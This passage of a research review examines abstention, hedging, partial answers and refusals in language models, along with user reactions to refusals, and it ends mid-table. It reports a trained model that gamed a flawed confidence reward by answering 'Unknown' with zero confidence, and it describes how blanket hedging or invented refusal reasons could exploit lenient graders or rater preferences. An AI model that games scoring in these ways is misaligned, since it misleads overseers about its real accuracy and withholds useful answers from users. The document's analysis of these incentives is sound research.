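A lenient rule lets a model avoid the error penalty while still giving its guess. If every hedged reply counts as an abstention, a model that hedges every reply scores γ on every question. With γ at 0, that would raise the final OLMo 3 model's score from −0.23 to 0. Replying only "I don't know" to every question would score the same, but the hedging model still gives users all its guesses, including the wrong ones. It could score higher by answering plainly above the threshold and hedging below it. Its score would then match that of a model that abstains perfectly, even though every reply would contain an answer.

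The incentive to hedge is stronger if a grader checks for a correct answer before it checks for an abstention. A hedged guess then earns 1 point when it is right and γ when it is wrong. With γ at 0, a penalty of 3 and a 60% chance of being right, a hedged guess averages 0.6 points, compared with −0.6 for a plain answer and 0 for "I don't know". Hedging has the highest average score whenever the outcome is uncertain, so a model scores best by hedging nearly every answer. The phrase-based grader in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* avoids this problem by checking for abstention first, so a hedged guess earns nothing even if it is correct.

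A benchmark can also reward hedging through the metric it emphasises. Kirichenko and colleagues focus on recall, the share of questions calling for abstention on which the model abstains. A model that added enough caveats to every reply would have a recall near 100%. But if half the questions were answerable, its precision, the share of its abstentions that were appropriate, would be only 50%. The models they tested generally had high precision, which is evidence against hedging on that scale. However, they did not train any models to satisfy the judge, so their results can't show what such training would do.

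The nearest evidence from training concerns a different loophole. Tan and colleagues trained small models to give an answer along with a confidence c between 0 and 1. In one of their schemes, a correct answer earned 1 − 2(1 − c)² and a wrong one −2c². A model that has probability p of being right and honestly reports c = p earns an average of

p[1 − 2(1 − p)²] − (1 − p) · 2p² = 2p² − p.

An honest attempt earns a negative score on average when p is below 0.5, while a deliberately wrong answer with confidence near 0 earns almost exactly 0. At p = 0.3, an honest attempt averages −0.12, so the model scores higher by answering wrongly on purpose.

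Qwen 2.5 3B, the model the researchers tested most widely, appears to have learned this. On questions about documents, some of which they had removed, its accuracy was 53% on easy questions and 10% on hard ones, compared with 63% and 21% after training that rewarded only correctness. One would expect this pattern if the model gave up mainly where it was likely to fail. On a set of difficult mathematics problems, accuracy fell to almost zero. By the end of training under flawed schemes like this one, the model sometimes replied "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. When the researchers replaced the 2 in both formulas with 1, an honest attempt scored p² on average, which is never negative, and accuracy stayed close to the level reached by rewarding correctness alone.

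These models learned to give the worthless reply "Unknown" because it scored better than an honest attempt, even though it counted as a wrong answer. Lenient judging was not the cause, but it creates a similar incentive to hedge. Hedged guesses would also be harder to detect than "Unknown", because accuracy might not fall.

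## Partial answers, vaguer answers and explained refusals

A model that is unsure when a footbridge opened can say "It was most likely 1931, but I'm not sure", which expresses doubt but is as precise as a plain "1931". It can also give a less precise answer, such as "the 1930s". Ellinger and Groh (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence*, point out that "probably" in front of a full date doesn't tell the user whether the day, the month or the year is in doubt. Giving only the year shows how precisely the model can answer.

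A *partial answer* gives less than the user asked for but more than nothing, such as a decade in place of a date. When a model can give partial answers, "I don't know" is the least informative of several possible replies, and how much the model loses by saying it depends on how good its best alternative is.

### Choosing a step on the ladder

Suppose a user asks for someone's date of birth. The model's guess at the full date has a 40% chance of being right, its guess at the year 70%, and its guess at the decade 95%. A correct date earns 1 point, a correct year 0.6, a correct decade 0.3, and silence 0. Any wrong reply loses λ points. A reply with probability p of being right and value v then scores, on average,

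p · v − (1 − p) · λ.

| Reply | Chance of being right | Value if right | Score at λ = 0.2 | Score at λ = 1 | Score at λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full date | 0.4 | 1 | 0.28 | −0.2 | −5.6 |
| Year | 0.7 | 0.6 | **0.36** | 0.12 | −2.58 |
| Decade | 0.95 | 0.3 | 0.275 | **0.235** | −0.215 |
| "I don't know" | – | 0 | 0 | 0 | **0** |

As the penalty λ rises, the best reply changes from giving the year to giving the decade at λ = 0.54, and then to giving no answer at λ = 5.7. Giving the full date is never the best reply. Even with no penalty, it scores 0.40 on average, compared with 0.42 for the year.

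A test that accepted only full dates would hide most of this. With λ = 1, the answer threshold for the date is 0.5, so the model should abstain and score 0. If partial answers count, abstaining scores 0.235 points less on average than giving the decade. With λ = 10, the model gives up nothing by abstaining, because every partial answer would lose points on average.

Partial answers also raise the confidence threshold for giving a full one. The threshold is t = (λ + γ) / (1 + λ), where γ is the score of the alternative to answering. If that alternative is giving only the decade, which scores 0.235 points, the threshold for giving the full date at λ = 1 rises from 0.5 to about 0.62.

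An answer at any level of precision scores better on average than silence when its probability of being right, p, exceeds λ / (v + λ), where v is the credit for a right answer and λ is the penalty for a wrong one. At λ = 1, this threshold is 0.5 for the date, 0.63 for the year and 0.77 for the decade. A vaguer answer has to be more reliable because it earns less when it is right and loses just as much when it is wrong. The equal penalty is a simplification, also found in Ellinger and Groh's scoring, where a date with the right year and the wrong day loses as much as a date in the wrong century.

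### Earlier work on answer granularity

In *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap*, Yona (2024) noted that "August 4, 1961" and "1961" are both correct answers when someone asks when Barack Obama was born, but standard tests compare a reply with reference answers at a single level of detail. Yona built a test that lists correct answers at several levels of detail for each question, and proposed a method that samples several replies and returns a coarser answer where they disagree. If the samples gave three different days in 1961, the method could return "1961". When coarser answers counted as correct, the method raised accuracy by nearly 20 points on average, and by more for obscure subjects. Higher accuracy isn't necessarily an improvement, because an answer as vague as "the 20th century" would be right even more often. Yona's test therefore also scores how informative each answer is.

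Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026) explain in *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* that a hierarchical classifier that isn't sure whether a picture shows a golden retriever can answer "dog" instead of abstaining. They apply the idea to long texts, where abstaining from the whole reply is especially wasteful because one doubtful date in a biography could mean withholding dozens of other claims.

### Selective Abstraction step by step

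Their method, Selective Abstraction, revises a reply after the model has written it. The same model does the work at every stage:

1. It splits the reply into *atomic claims*, short statements that each give one fact about one thing. "Amelia Earhart was an American aviator born on July 24, 1897" becomes separate claims about her nationality, her profession and her date of birth.
2. It rates its confidence in each claim from 0 to 100.
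3. For each claim rated below a chosen threshold, it writes an *abstraction sequence*, a series of vaguer versions that must each follow from the one before. The prompt's example for dates runs from "March 3, 1920" through "March 1920", "1920" and "1920s" to "20th century". The final step in any sequence is to drop the claim.
4. It rates its confidence in each version, and the system selects the most specific one above the threshold.
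5. It rewrites the selected statements as continuous text.

Goren and colleagues checked 582 steps in these sequences by hand and found that 96.2% were vaguer than the previous version and followed from it.

One example is a biography of the film director George Cukor written by gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI. The original text gave his birth as 4 August 1899 in St. Paul, Minnesota, but he was born on 7 July 1899 in New York. At a threshold of 75, the rewritten text had "in the 1890s in St. Paul, Minnesota", which removed the wrong date but kept the wrong city. At 98, only the 1890s remained. Across the whole biography, the share of unsupported claims fell from 70% to 38% at the first threshold and 17% at the second, while the text kept 68% and 18% of its information. The last version also included the sentence "At the end of his life, Cukor was an older adult", which is true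 but gives almost no information.

The selection step uses only the model's confidence in each version, not the points that version is worth, so no single threshold makes the best choice for every question. With λ = 1, the best reply in the ladder example is the decade, and the system will skip the year only if the threshold is at least 0.7. In another question, the full date might be a wild guess, while the year has a 65% chance of being right and the decade a 70% chance. The year is then the best reply, with an expected score of 0.04 points against −0.09 for the decade, but the system will select it only if the threshold is below 0.65.

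Goren and colleagues set a target error rate instead of assigning values. They run the method on a calibration set of prompts, check which claims are correct, and choose the threshold that should bring the error rate on new replies close to the target. As with classifiers, the target replaces an explicit penalty for errors.

### How much the method gains

Goren and colleagues measured risk as the share of claims in a text that an automated fact-checker could not support from Wikipedia, so a true claim that Wikipedia doesn't mention counts as an error. They also measured how much information a text keeps, which they call "coverage". This differs from the share of questions answered, so "retained information" is a clearer name.

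Their measure depends on how far a claim narrows down the possibilities. If there are N things of a given kind and n of them fit the claim, the claim's information is

I = 1 − log n / log N.

Wikidata, a public database, lists 12,352,844 people, including 20,313 born in London and 135,340 born in England. A claim that fits fewer people carries more information, so "born in London" scores 0.39 units and "born in England" 0.28. The vaguer claim keeps about 70% of the information. "Is a person" carries none. Retained information is the total for the rewritten text divided by the total for the original. The measure is rough, and on 500 claims it differed by 0.135 on average from an AI annotator's estimates from web searches.

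The main experiment used GPT-5.2, two open models from OpenAI and two from Alibaba's Qwen family. The models wrote biographies of 183 people from the FactScore benchmark and answered 76 questions on varied subjects from LongFact. For each model, Goren and colleagues plotted risk against retained information at every threshold and measured the area under the curve. A smaller area means fewer errors for the same amount of information.

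Selective Abstraction reduced this area by an average of 20.68% on FactScore and 13.24% on LongFact compared with deleting doubtful claims. The largest reduction, 35.61%, was for GPT-5.2's biographies. A simpler method, in which the model revised each doubtful claim once to remove or soften whatever it was unsure of, did almost as well without a sequence of versions. Selective Abstraction's area was on average only 7.13% smaller than the simpler method's on FactScore and 8.28% smaller on LongFact. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from having any option between keeping a claim and deleting it.

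Working claim by claim also helped. At the same level of retained information, revising the whole reply at once gave an error rate 11 percentage points higher than Selective Abstraction's on FactScore and 4 points higher on LongFact. When a prompt instead asked the model to choose a suitable level of detail while writing, the gaps were 12 and 10 points. But the method's extra steps slowed OpenAI's larger open model from an average of 109 seconds to 281 on ten biographies.

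### Training a model to choose the level itself

Ellinger and Groh trained four open models to answer directly at a suitable level of precision. They asked each model 20 times for the date or place of a well-known person's birth or death, and the training target was the most precise value that at least 16 replies supported. If the replies gave different days in 1879, for example, the model learned to answer "1879". If at least 16 replies gave usable values but no value had the support of 16, it learned to answer "I don't know". Because the target depended on agreement rather than truth, a model that consistently gave the same false date would learn to keep giving it.

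For scoring, they calculated the value of each level instead of choosing it by hand. A correct date that leaves a range of w years earns

log(1000 / w) / log(365,000),

where 1,000 years is the range they assume before any answer, and 365,000 is roughly the number of days in it. A full date earns 1, a year 0.54, a decade 0.36 and a century 0.18, which is close to the values in the ladder example. No answer earns 0 and any error loses 1 point.

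After training, the models' accuracy on dates rose by 9 to 42 percentage points, and their average score rose by 0.18 to 0.77 points. A model could achieve some of these gains by always being vague. To test this, Ellinger and Groh cut all the untrained models' answers to a single level of detail, whichever gave the best score in hindsight. The three smaller models still scored higher than this after training, which suggests that they had learned to vary the level of detail from question to question.

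### Declining one part of a task

A reply can also answer some parts of a question and decline others. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Calculation and Rejection Diverge in Language Models Tested at Known Mechanical Limits*, gave models engineering problems about steel beams that each asked for four quantities. In half of the problems, the stated load was heavy enough to make the beam collapse, so one quantity, the bending moment left in the beam after unloading, had no valid value. The other three did not depend on that load and still had correct answers. A model that declines here is recognising an impossible request rather than admitting ignorance, but the reply's format matters in the same way for both.

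In the ordinary format, a single status of "solved" or "cannot solve" applied to all four quantities, so a model could decline the impossible one only by giving up three correct answers. Suppose each correct quantity scores 1 point and each wrong one loses λ. Answering everything scores 3 − λ and declining everything scores 0, so falsely reporting "solved" scores higher whenever λ is below 3. With a separate status for each quantity, the model can decline the impossible one, answer the other three and score 3.

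Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 rejected 3 of 20 impossible beam problems under the ordinary format, which has a single status for the whole answer. It rejected 10 when Yang and Wang kept the single status but told it to decline if any quantity had no valid value. With a separate status for each quantity, it rejected 14, each time declining only the impossible part and answering the other three correctly. It wrongly rejected none of the 20 possible problems in any format. The change in wording accounts for most of the improvement, and the increase from 10 to 14 could be due to chance.

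The benefit did not carry over consistently to new problems. Separate statuses again produced four more rejections when Opus 5 was given new beam problems, a difference that could also be due to chance, but fewer on problems about spinning disks. They made no difference for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash on the new beam problems. Yang and Wang conclude that the format is not a general remedy.

Yang and Wang also tested whether models accept impossible problems in order to keep the valid answers. If so, a model with a single status should reject fewer problems when rejection would lose more valid answers. On another set of new beams, Opus 5 instead rejected more, from 14 of 20 when the problem asked only for the impossible quantity to 18 of 20 when it also asked for three valid ones. The calculation above therefore shows how many points an honest model loses by having a single status, but it doesn't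 explain Opus 5's mistakes. In many of the replies it labelled "solved", Opus 5 had written that the load exceeded the limit. When asked only whether the load or speed was possible, it rejected all 40 impossible designs in a further set.

A system needs the same skill when its reference material answers only part of a question. A student might ask an admissions assistant whether an overseas degree qualifies, what English score the course requires and whether an average of 70% is enough, when the material covers only the first two points. Mohammadi (2026), in *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, tested Claude Haiku 4.5 and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on 30 cases built from three-part questions like this. Without further instructions, Haiku made unsupported claims about 71% of the parts the material did not cover, and Llama about 90%. When one added sentence told the models to answer only from the material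 and to say where it had no answer, the rates fell to 0% and 6%. However, Llama also withheld answers to 7% of the parts it could have answered, up from 1%.

With that instruction, the main remaining fault was overstatement. For example, where the material said that most programmes require a score of 6.5, a model might reply that the required score is 6.5, which is more definite than the evidence supports. The measured rate depends on the judge. Claude Haiku 4.5 found added or strengthened claims in 2% of its own answers to covered parts and 8% of Llama's, while the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 found them in 17% of Haiku's and 19% of Llama's. Mohammadi, who wrote the rules and labelled the test replies alone, also found this verdict the hardest to apply.

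### Refusals that explain themselves

A refusal is more useful than silence if it tells the user what is missing. *Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) tested models on questions that are clear but can't be answered reliably from the information supplied. One example asks for the value of x² + y without defining y. A good refusal identifies y as the problem rather than something irrelevant. As with the beams, the correct response is to report a fault in the question, but the results show how much a model's ability to refuse can differ from its ability to explain why.

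| Model | Refused | Refused and explained correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33.8% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 47.2% | 2.3% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 56.9% | 30.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 52.2% | 46.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 58.4% | 50.1% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 9.4% | 0.6% |
| Abstain-R1 (Qwen2.5 3B after training) | 68.1% | 55.1% |

Qwen2.5 32B explained only 54% of its refusals correctly. It would rank above DeepSeek-R1 on a test that counted only refusals, although DeepSeek-R1 gave users a correct explanation much more often. OpenAI's o4-mini, which graded the explanations, agreed with two human raters on 86 of 100 samples. It was usually stricter than the raters when they disagreed, so the true rates may be somewhat higher.

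The figures are low partly because the models had not been shown what a good refusal looks like. When the prompt included five worked examples, only one of them unanswerable, Qwen2.5 32B's rate of correctly explained refusals rose from 30.7% to 60.1%, higher than the trained model's rate. Qwen2.5 7B's rate rose from 2.3% to 36.7%, even though the model refused slightly less often than before.

Liang and colleagues trained Abstain-R1 first on worked examples and then by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out replies and receives a numerical reward for each. For a question with an answer, a correct reply earned 1, a wrong one 0, and "I don't know" −1. For a question with no answer, "I don't know" earned 0.3, and a correct explanation added 0.7. The reward for abstaining therefore depended on the refusal's text, whereas other training rewards differ mainly in how they penalize errors.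 But a refusal with an invented explanation earned 0.3, the same as one with no explanation. In the footbridge example, this reward would not discourage the model from making up a story that records were lost.

The reward for explanations had a modest effect. The trained model correctly explained 81% of its refusals with the reward and 78% without it. The worked examples mattered far more. When Liang and colleagues skipped them and used only reinforcement learning, the model still refused 65.1% of the unanswerable questions but explained only 8.5% of them correctly.

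They also varied the penalty for saying "I don't know" to a question that had an answer:

| Penalty | Answerable: correct | Answerable: declined | Unanswerable: refused | Unanswerable: refused and explained correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 46.1% | 36.2% | 82.4% | 63.8% |
| 0.5 | 57.1% | 22.8% | 63.9% | 50.4% |
| 1 | 57.2% | 20.4% | 68.1% | 55.1% |

A model can't be certain which kind of question it faces, so the penalty changes how suspicious it should be before it refuses. Let q be the probability that the question has no answer. Suppose the model would get the question right half the time if it had an answer, and would explain the fault correctly 80% of the time if it didn't. Refusing then earns an average of 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.86 on an unanswerable question. With a penalty d for wrongly declining, refusing is better when

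0.86q − d(1 − q) > 0.5(1 − q).

The model should refuse once q is above 37% if there is no penalty, and once q is above 64% if the penalty is 1. As this predicts, raising the penalty from 0 to 0.5 made the model decline fewer answerable questions, and its accuracy on them rose by 11 percentage points. Doubling the penalty to 1 changed much less, and refusals of unanswerable questions even rose slightly.

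Sometimes the user has the missing information, and the model can ask for it. *PassiveQA* (Baidya, 2026) separates answering, asking and abstaining, and describes abstention as a safe floor that provides no useful information. In one example, a user asks whether they are entitled to redundancy pay. The law requires two years of service, and the user has worked for fourteen months but hasn't said so. Asking about length of service takes one more exchange and can lead to a full answer. If the system's material doesn't cover redundancy pay, the model should abstain, because asking would only waste the user's time.

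### Who sets the value of a vaguer answer

The values of 0.6 for a year and 0.3 for a decade were assumptions. A formula such as Ellinger and Groh's also depends on what the user already knows, though it looks more objective. If the user knows that the person was born in the 20th century, the starting range is 100 years instead of 1,000. The value of a correct decade then falls from 0.36 to 0.22, and the value of a correct year from 0.54 to 0.44. With the probabilities in the ladder example, silence would become the best reply at a penalty of about 4.2 instead of 6.8.

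The formula also measures how informative an answer is rather than how useful, so it gives the same values for users with different needs. Someone filling in an official form may only be able to use the full date, so at λ = 1 the model should say "I don't know". Someone who wants to know which generation a writer belonged to may need only the decade. If a correct decade is worth a full point to them, giving the decade scores 0.9 on average.

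Ellinger and Groh also compared answers by ranking them, without giving them numerical scores. A correct answer ranks above an abstention, an abstention ranks above an error, and the more specific of two correct answers ranks higher. Under this ranking, "an author" is a better reply than "I don't know" to a question about who wrote a book, although it tells the user nothing new. Ellinger and Groh therefore also compared their models with generic answers like this.

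Goren and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol judge 100 pairs of replies, each with an original and a version revised by Selective Abstraction. They told it to choose as if it had asked the question, without telling it which version was which. By majority over three rounds, it preferred the revised version in 58 pairs and the original in 21, with 21 ties. The revised version won 73.4% of the decided pairs overall, but only 3 of 15 for replies by GPT-5.2, the strongest of the five models. In many of the pairs that the revised version lost, the two replies were about equally accurate, and the original was more detailed or better organised. A threshold that improves a weak model's replies may therefore make a strong model's replies worse.

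In a company, policy may determine whether a partial answer is acceptable, rather than the user or the model's developer. In *Partial Evidence Bench*, Tallam (2026) built 72 tasks for systems that are allowed to read only some of an organisation's documents. In one, the documents the system can see support going ahead cautiously with a business deal, but a restricted file reveals an uninsured liability that should stop it. A recommendation based on the visible documents would describe them accurately and still mislead the reader. Tallam scores the report of what is missing separately from the answer. Half the tasks allow a partial answer. In the other half, including the business deal, policy forbids one, and if essential evidence is out of reach, the correct response is to withhold the recommendation and report which evidence is missing.

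## How people react to refusals

Researchers have tried several ways of measuring how a refusal affects the person who receives it. Some ask people to rate refusals or to vote between two replies. Others record whether people continue the conversation, or how many questions they get right with an AI's help. In ratings and votes, people mostly prefer a doubtful answer to no answer, but they can end up with the right answer more often when the model refuses.

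### Ratings of true answers, false answers and refusals

Nahar, Lee and colleagues asked 599 people in the United States to rate replies from what looked like a live chatbot (*When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, 2026). Each person saw 18 factual questions on subjects such as health, law and finance, each with one reply. OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had written the replies in advance. Some were true, some were plausible falsehoods the models had been asked to write, and some were refusals with a fixed wording, such as "I'm unable to answer that question."

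Of the five groups of participants, one saw no refusals, two saw two refusals per person, and two saw four. Half of the remaining replies were true and half were false. One of the two-refusal groups and one of the four-refusal groups also saw a reason for the refusals, either that the AI had found too little relevant information or that the information conflicted. Participants rated their satisfaction with every reply from 1 ("not at all satisfied") to 5 ("completely satisfied").

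| Group | True answers | False answers | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| No refusals | 3.78 | 2.97 | – |
| 2 refusals, no reason | 3.75 | 2.98 | 1.23 |
| 2 refusals with reasons | 3.77 | 2.99 | 1.91 |
| 4 refusals, no reason | 3.75 | 3.03 | 1.24 |
| 4 refusals with reasons | 3.78 | 3.09 | 1.41 |

In every group that saw refusals, people were most satisfied with true answers, less satisfied with false ones, and least satisfied with refusals. They did see a difference in accuracy between true and false answers, rating true ones at about 3.9 and false ones at about 3.1 on a separate scale from 1 to 5.

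Giving a reason raised satisfaction with rare refusals from 1.23 to 1.91. With frequent refusals, the rise from 1.24 to 1.41 could be due to chance. Even the rare, explained refusals scored more than a point below false answers. They also slightly lowered a participant's average satisfaction over all 18 replies, from 3.38 to 3.21.

Nahar and colleagues invented the reasons and attached them to questions that the models had also answered correctly, with the right answer supplied. Participants had no way to know this, and their ratings did not depend on which of the two reasons they saw. Satisfaction ratings like these can't show whether an explanation is honest or invented, like the story of lost records in the footbridge example.

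Nahar and colleagues found that refusing some questions did not make a system's other answers more credible, although refusals might suggest that it chooses its questions carefully. People rated the answers as about equally accurate in all five groups, which was correct because half the answers were false in every group. When a real model declines its most doubtful questions, its remaining answers are more reliable, but this experiment can't show whether users would notice.

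Refusals also had no clear effect on people's overall opinion of the system, which the researchers measured with 13 questions about qualities such as competence, friendliness and usefulness. Nahar and colleagues cite a similar result from an earlier study of classifiers, in which people judged a system that withheld uncertain predictions to be as competent and trustworthy as one that predicted every case. Refusals may still affect what people do, since the clinicians studied by Jabbour and colleagues omitted more treatments when an AI deferred.

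The experiment also measured *need for cognitive closure*, a person's desire for definite answers and dislike of ambiguity. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how well six statements described them, such as "I don't like situations that are uncertain". The gap in satisfaction between answers and refusals barely varied with need for closure. It was 1.93 points for people one standard deviation above the average and 1.96 for those one below it.

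People with a high need for closure gave the system that never refused an overall rating 0.41 points above those that did, while people with an average or low need showed no reliable preference. The high-need group was also worse at telling true answers from false ones. Their accuracy ratings for the two differed by 0.72 points, compared with 0.93 for people with a low need. A company that removed refusals to please these users would therefore give more false answers to the people least likely to spot them.

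### Ignorance and ethical refusals

Much of the other evidence comes from refusals on ethical or safety grounds. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, separated these from what he calls technical refusals. His data came from Chatbot Arena, where users enter a prompt, see replies from two models and vote for one or declare a tie. Pasch trained a classifier to label the replies in 49,938 such comparisons, and it was right 88% of the time on test examples. He put replies that mentioned a limitation but still attempted the task in a separate category, "disclaimers".

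| Reply | Share of comparisons won | Share won against an ordinary reply |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 36% | – |
| Ethical disclaimer | 38% | 27% |
| Technical disclaimer | 30% | 25% |
| Technical refusal | 16% | 13% |
| Ethical refusal | 8% | 4% |

Technical refusals are the closest thing to abstentions in these data, but they also include cases where a model can't look something up, such as today's gold price. Technical refusals did better than ethical refusals and much worse than replies that expressed doubt and tried anyway. The votes don't show whether the competing answers were true, so some refusals may have lost to correct answers that voters had good reason to prefer.

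Longer ethical refusals won more often, by 9 percentage points for each standard deviation of length, but length had no reliable effect on technical refusals. Technical refusals won slightly more often when their content was closer to the user's prompt, by 2.5 points per standard deviation. Advice based on ethical refusals, such as to write longer ones, may therefore not apply when a model doesn't know the answer.

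In *As an AI language model, I cannot*, Wester, Schrills and colleagues (2024) studied how people react to different styles of denial, for both technical inability and policy. According to *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), which classifies how models decline requests, people found brief denials more frustrating and less useful and relevant than replies that gave information or redirected them. Nahar and colleagues similarly found higher ratings for refusals that were rare and came with reasons.

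*Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) covers only safety refusals. Its participants reacted worse to a flat refusal than to a reply that gave safe general information and left out the harmful details, though they liked a full answer best. The type of reply accounted for about 22% of the variation in their views of how the model should behave, and the user's reason for asking accounted for almost none. A model that gives a decade because it doesn't know the exact date is also giving a partial answer, but for lack of knowledge rather than for safety.

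Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, used two public collections of chat logs to study whether people stop using a system that refuses, which ratings and votes don't show. Because models' outputs are partly random, the same model sometimes refuses a prompt and sometimes answers a nearly identical one. Kireyev treated this variation as a natural experiment and compared how often users sent another message after refusals and after answers. The analysis covered 15 models and only prompts with some sign of risky content, and the refusals were again mostly safety refusals.

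In 7 of the 13 combinations of model and dataset with enough data, a refusal clearly reduced the chance that the user would send another message, by between 3 and 17 percentage points. The largest drop was for the original GPT-4 of March 2023. The other 6 combinations showed no clear effect. Without the adjustment for prompts, some drops would have looked much larger. For Koala-13b, an open model, the drop was 21 points before the adjustment and 3 after it, because people who send risky prompts are less likely to continue whatever the reply. The drop also depended on who was asking. For the same version of GPT-4o, it was 7.6 points in one sample of users and 2.9 in another.

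Another message from the user isn't always a good sign. In one set of GPT-3.5 conversations, 78% of the non-empty messages that followed a refusal repeated or escalated the refused request. And a user who leaves after a full answer may have got everything they wanted. Kireyev suggests applying the method to other features of replies, such as hedging. For ordinary "I don't know" replies, it would measure whether users leave, but not whether leaving harms them.

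### How doubt affects people's accuracy

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, measured whether people reached the right answer. They gave 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any source they liked. Three of the four groups also saw answers from an AI search engine, with links, and the AI was wrong on four of the questions. For one of these groups, half of the AI's answers began with a first-person expression of doubt, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems", and for another, half began with an impersonal one, such as "It's not clear, but". The researchers randomly chose which answers to hedge, so hedged answers were no more likely to be wrong than the others.

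| Group | Correct overall | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong | Wish to use the system (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 74.2% | 77.9% | 64.7% | – |
| AI without doubts | 63.9% | 88.5% | 33.0% | 3.25 |
| AI with first-person doubts | 72.8% | 90.2% | 47.8% | 2.91 |
| AI with impersonal doubts | 67.9% | 88.7% | 40.1% | 3.36 |

Expressing doubt in the first person raised people's accuracy by 9 percentage points and lowered their wish to use the system by a third of a point. Expressing it impersonally had no reliable effect on either. In the first-person group, people drew on their own web search for 34% of their final answers when the AI had expressed doubt, compared with 23% when it hadn't. Even uninformative doubts helped, because people otherwise trusted an unreliable system too much. With a more accurate AI, random doubts would more often lead people to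 question correct answers.

The people with no AI did best. They also spent less time on each question, 1.57 minutes compared with 2.13 for people who saw the AI's answers without any expressed uncertainty. About 93% of the answers from people with no AI drew on their own web searches, compared with 19% in the other group.

The wording of a doubt can greatly affect how much people rely on an answer. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that people relied on 4% of answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% of those that began "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96% of those that began "I am certain it's". All the percentages are multiples of 4, so each may come from only about 25 responses. The lowest figure gives some support to graders who count a heavily hedged guess as an abstention, since people treated it almost like one. But graders can't assume that every hedge has the effect of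 a refusal. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, people gave the same answer as the AI 73% of the time after the AI expressed doubt in the first person, though some would have reached that answer anyway, as people without the AI matched its answers 58% of the time.

### From ratings to a cost

The most direct way to turn satisfaction into a penalty would be to treat the ratings as points. In the group with two unexplained refusals, a true answer scored 3.75, a false one 2.98 and a refusal 1.23. If a true answer earns 1 and a refusal 0, a false answer earns about 0.69. The error penalty λ would then be about −0.69, which rewards errors. With these values, no answer threshold makes sense, and the model should always answer, even when it is certain to be wrong.

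The accuracy figures from Kim and colleagues give a very different result if the group with no AI stands in for people whose AI always refuses. Seeing a right answer raised people's accuracy by 10.6 points, from 77.9% to 88.5%, while seeing a wrong one lowered it by 31.7 points, from 64.7% to 33.0%. If no answer scores 0 and a right answer scores 1, the penalty for a wrong answer is about 3, which puts the answer threshold at about 0.75.

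This estimate is rough. It relies on four questions of each type and counts every mistake as equally serious. The people with no AI had not experienced a refusal, and they could search the web, which many users with urgent or obscure questions can't do successfully. Still, the two calculations differ in more than the size of the error penalty, since a false answer is better than a refusal in one and much worse in the other.

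This is partly because a false answer had no consequences for the people rating it. Nahar and colleagues paid $2.94 to everyone who finished and passed the attention checks, and they describe no bonus for judging accuracy well. The participants had not chosen the questions and did not have to act on the replies. One sample falsehood was that American lawyers may exaggerate to help a client. A participant could find this mildly satisfying and move on, while someone preparing for a trial might rely on it. Chatbot Arena voters write their own prompts, but they too can vote without acting on either reply.

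The ratings may also have been reasonable under those conditions. An accuracy rating of about 3.1 suggests that people were often unsure whether a false answer was true. If such an answer seems 50% likely to be right and errors carry no penalty, it is worth 0.5 points on average, more than the 0 for a refusal. With an error penalty of 3, the same answer is worth −1. A sensible person could therefore prefer the doubtful answer in a survey and the refusal when choosing a medicine. When Nahar and colleagues asked participants whether, in general, they would rather get some answer than none, the average response was close to neutral.

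What satisfies users can differ from what is good for them, and ratings from people with nothing at stake measure only satisfaction. Dissatisfaction still matters, because it can be unpleasant in itself and a dissatisfied user may leave a cautious system for one that guesses more. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, first-person expressions of doubt helped people answer correctly but made the system less attractive to them. A better measure would have people act on the replies and live with the consequences, then choose which system to keep using. The right penalty for a mistake would still differ between users, because the same mistake can be trivial for one and serious for another.

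### Ratings as a training signal

Developers often train chatbots with *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. People rate or compare replies, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the chatbot learns to write replies that the second model scores highly. Nahar and colleagues warn that such training could reward guessing. In their example, a user asks for the capital of Pennsylvania in 1850, and a rater prefers the wrong answer "State College" to a reply that admits uncertainty, because the wrong answer is at least concrete.

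Suppose the scores used in training matched the satisfaction ratings for the group with two unexplained refusals. A guess with probability p of being right would then score 2.98 + 0.77p on average, while a refusal would score 1.23. Guessing would score higher at every value of p, so training would discourage refusals even on questions the model had no chance of getting right.

Asking raters to check facts would solve only part of the problem, because they would also need to reward justified refusals. Even if they recognised every false answer and gave it 1, the lowest rating, a guess would still score better on average than an unexplained refusal whenever it was more than about 8% likely to be right. Rare refusals that gave a reason were rated higher, which would raise the threshold to about 33%. To raise it to 75%, raters would have to give refusals about 3.1, slightly more than they gave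 false answers in the experiment.

Training on these ratings could also teach the model to invent reasons for its refusals, as in the footbridge example, because participants preferred refusals with reasons even though the reasons were made up. The ratings might overstate the benefit of explanations. A rater who sees one refusal at a time can't tell how often the model refuses, and in the experiment explanations had no reliable benefit when refusals were frequent.

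Nahar and colleagues did not train a model on their ratings, so these effects are predictions. Their size would depend on what developers tell raters to reward and on whether the training scores correctness separately. With enough weight on correctness, a model could learn to abstain even if raters still found its refusals unsatisfying.

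## Stakes that depend on the user and on what follows a refusal

In the answer threshold, t = (λ + γ) / (1 + λ), both the error penalty λ and the abstention value γ can differ between users. The penalty depends on what the user will do with the answer, and the abstention value depends on what they can do if the model declines to answer. A model that gets the same question from two people may therefore have good reason to answer one and not the other.

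### One question, several thresholds

Suppose three journalists ask when the footbridge opened. Each would lose 3 points by printing the wrong year, and a score of 0 means they are as well off as if they had never asked. They differ only in what happens if the model declines to answer.

| After a refusal, the journalist | Abstention value γ | Answer threshold t |
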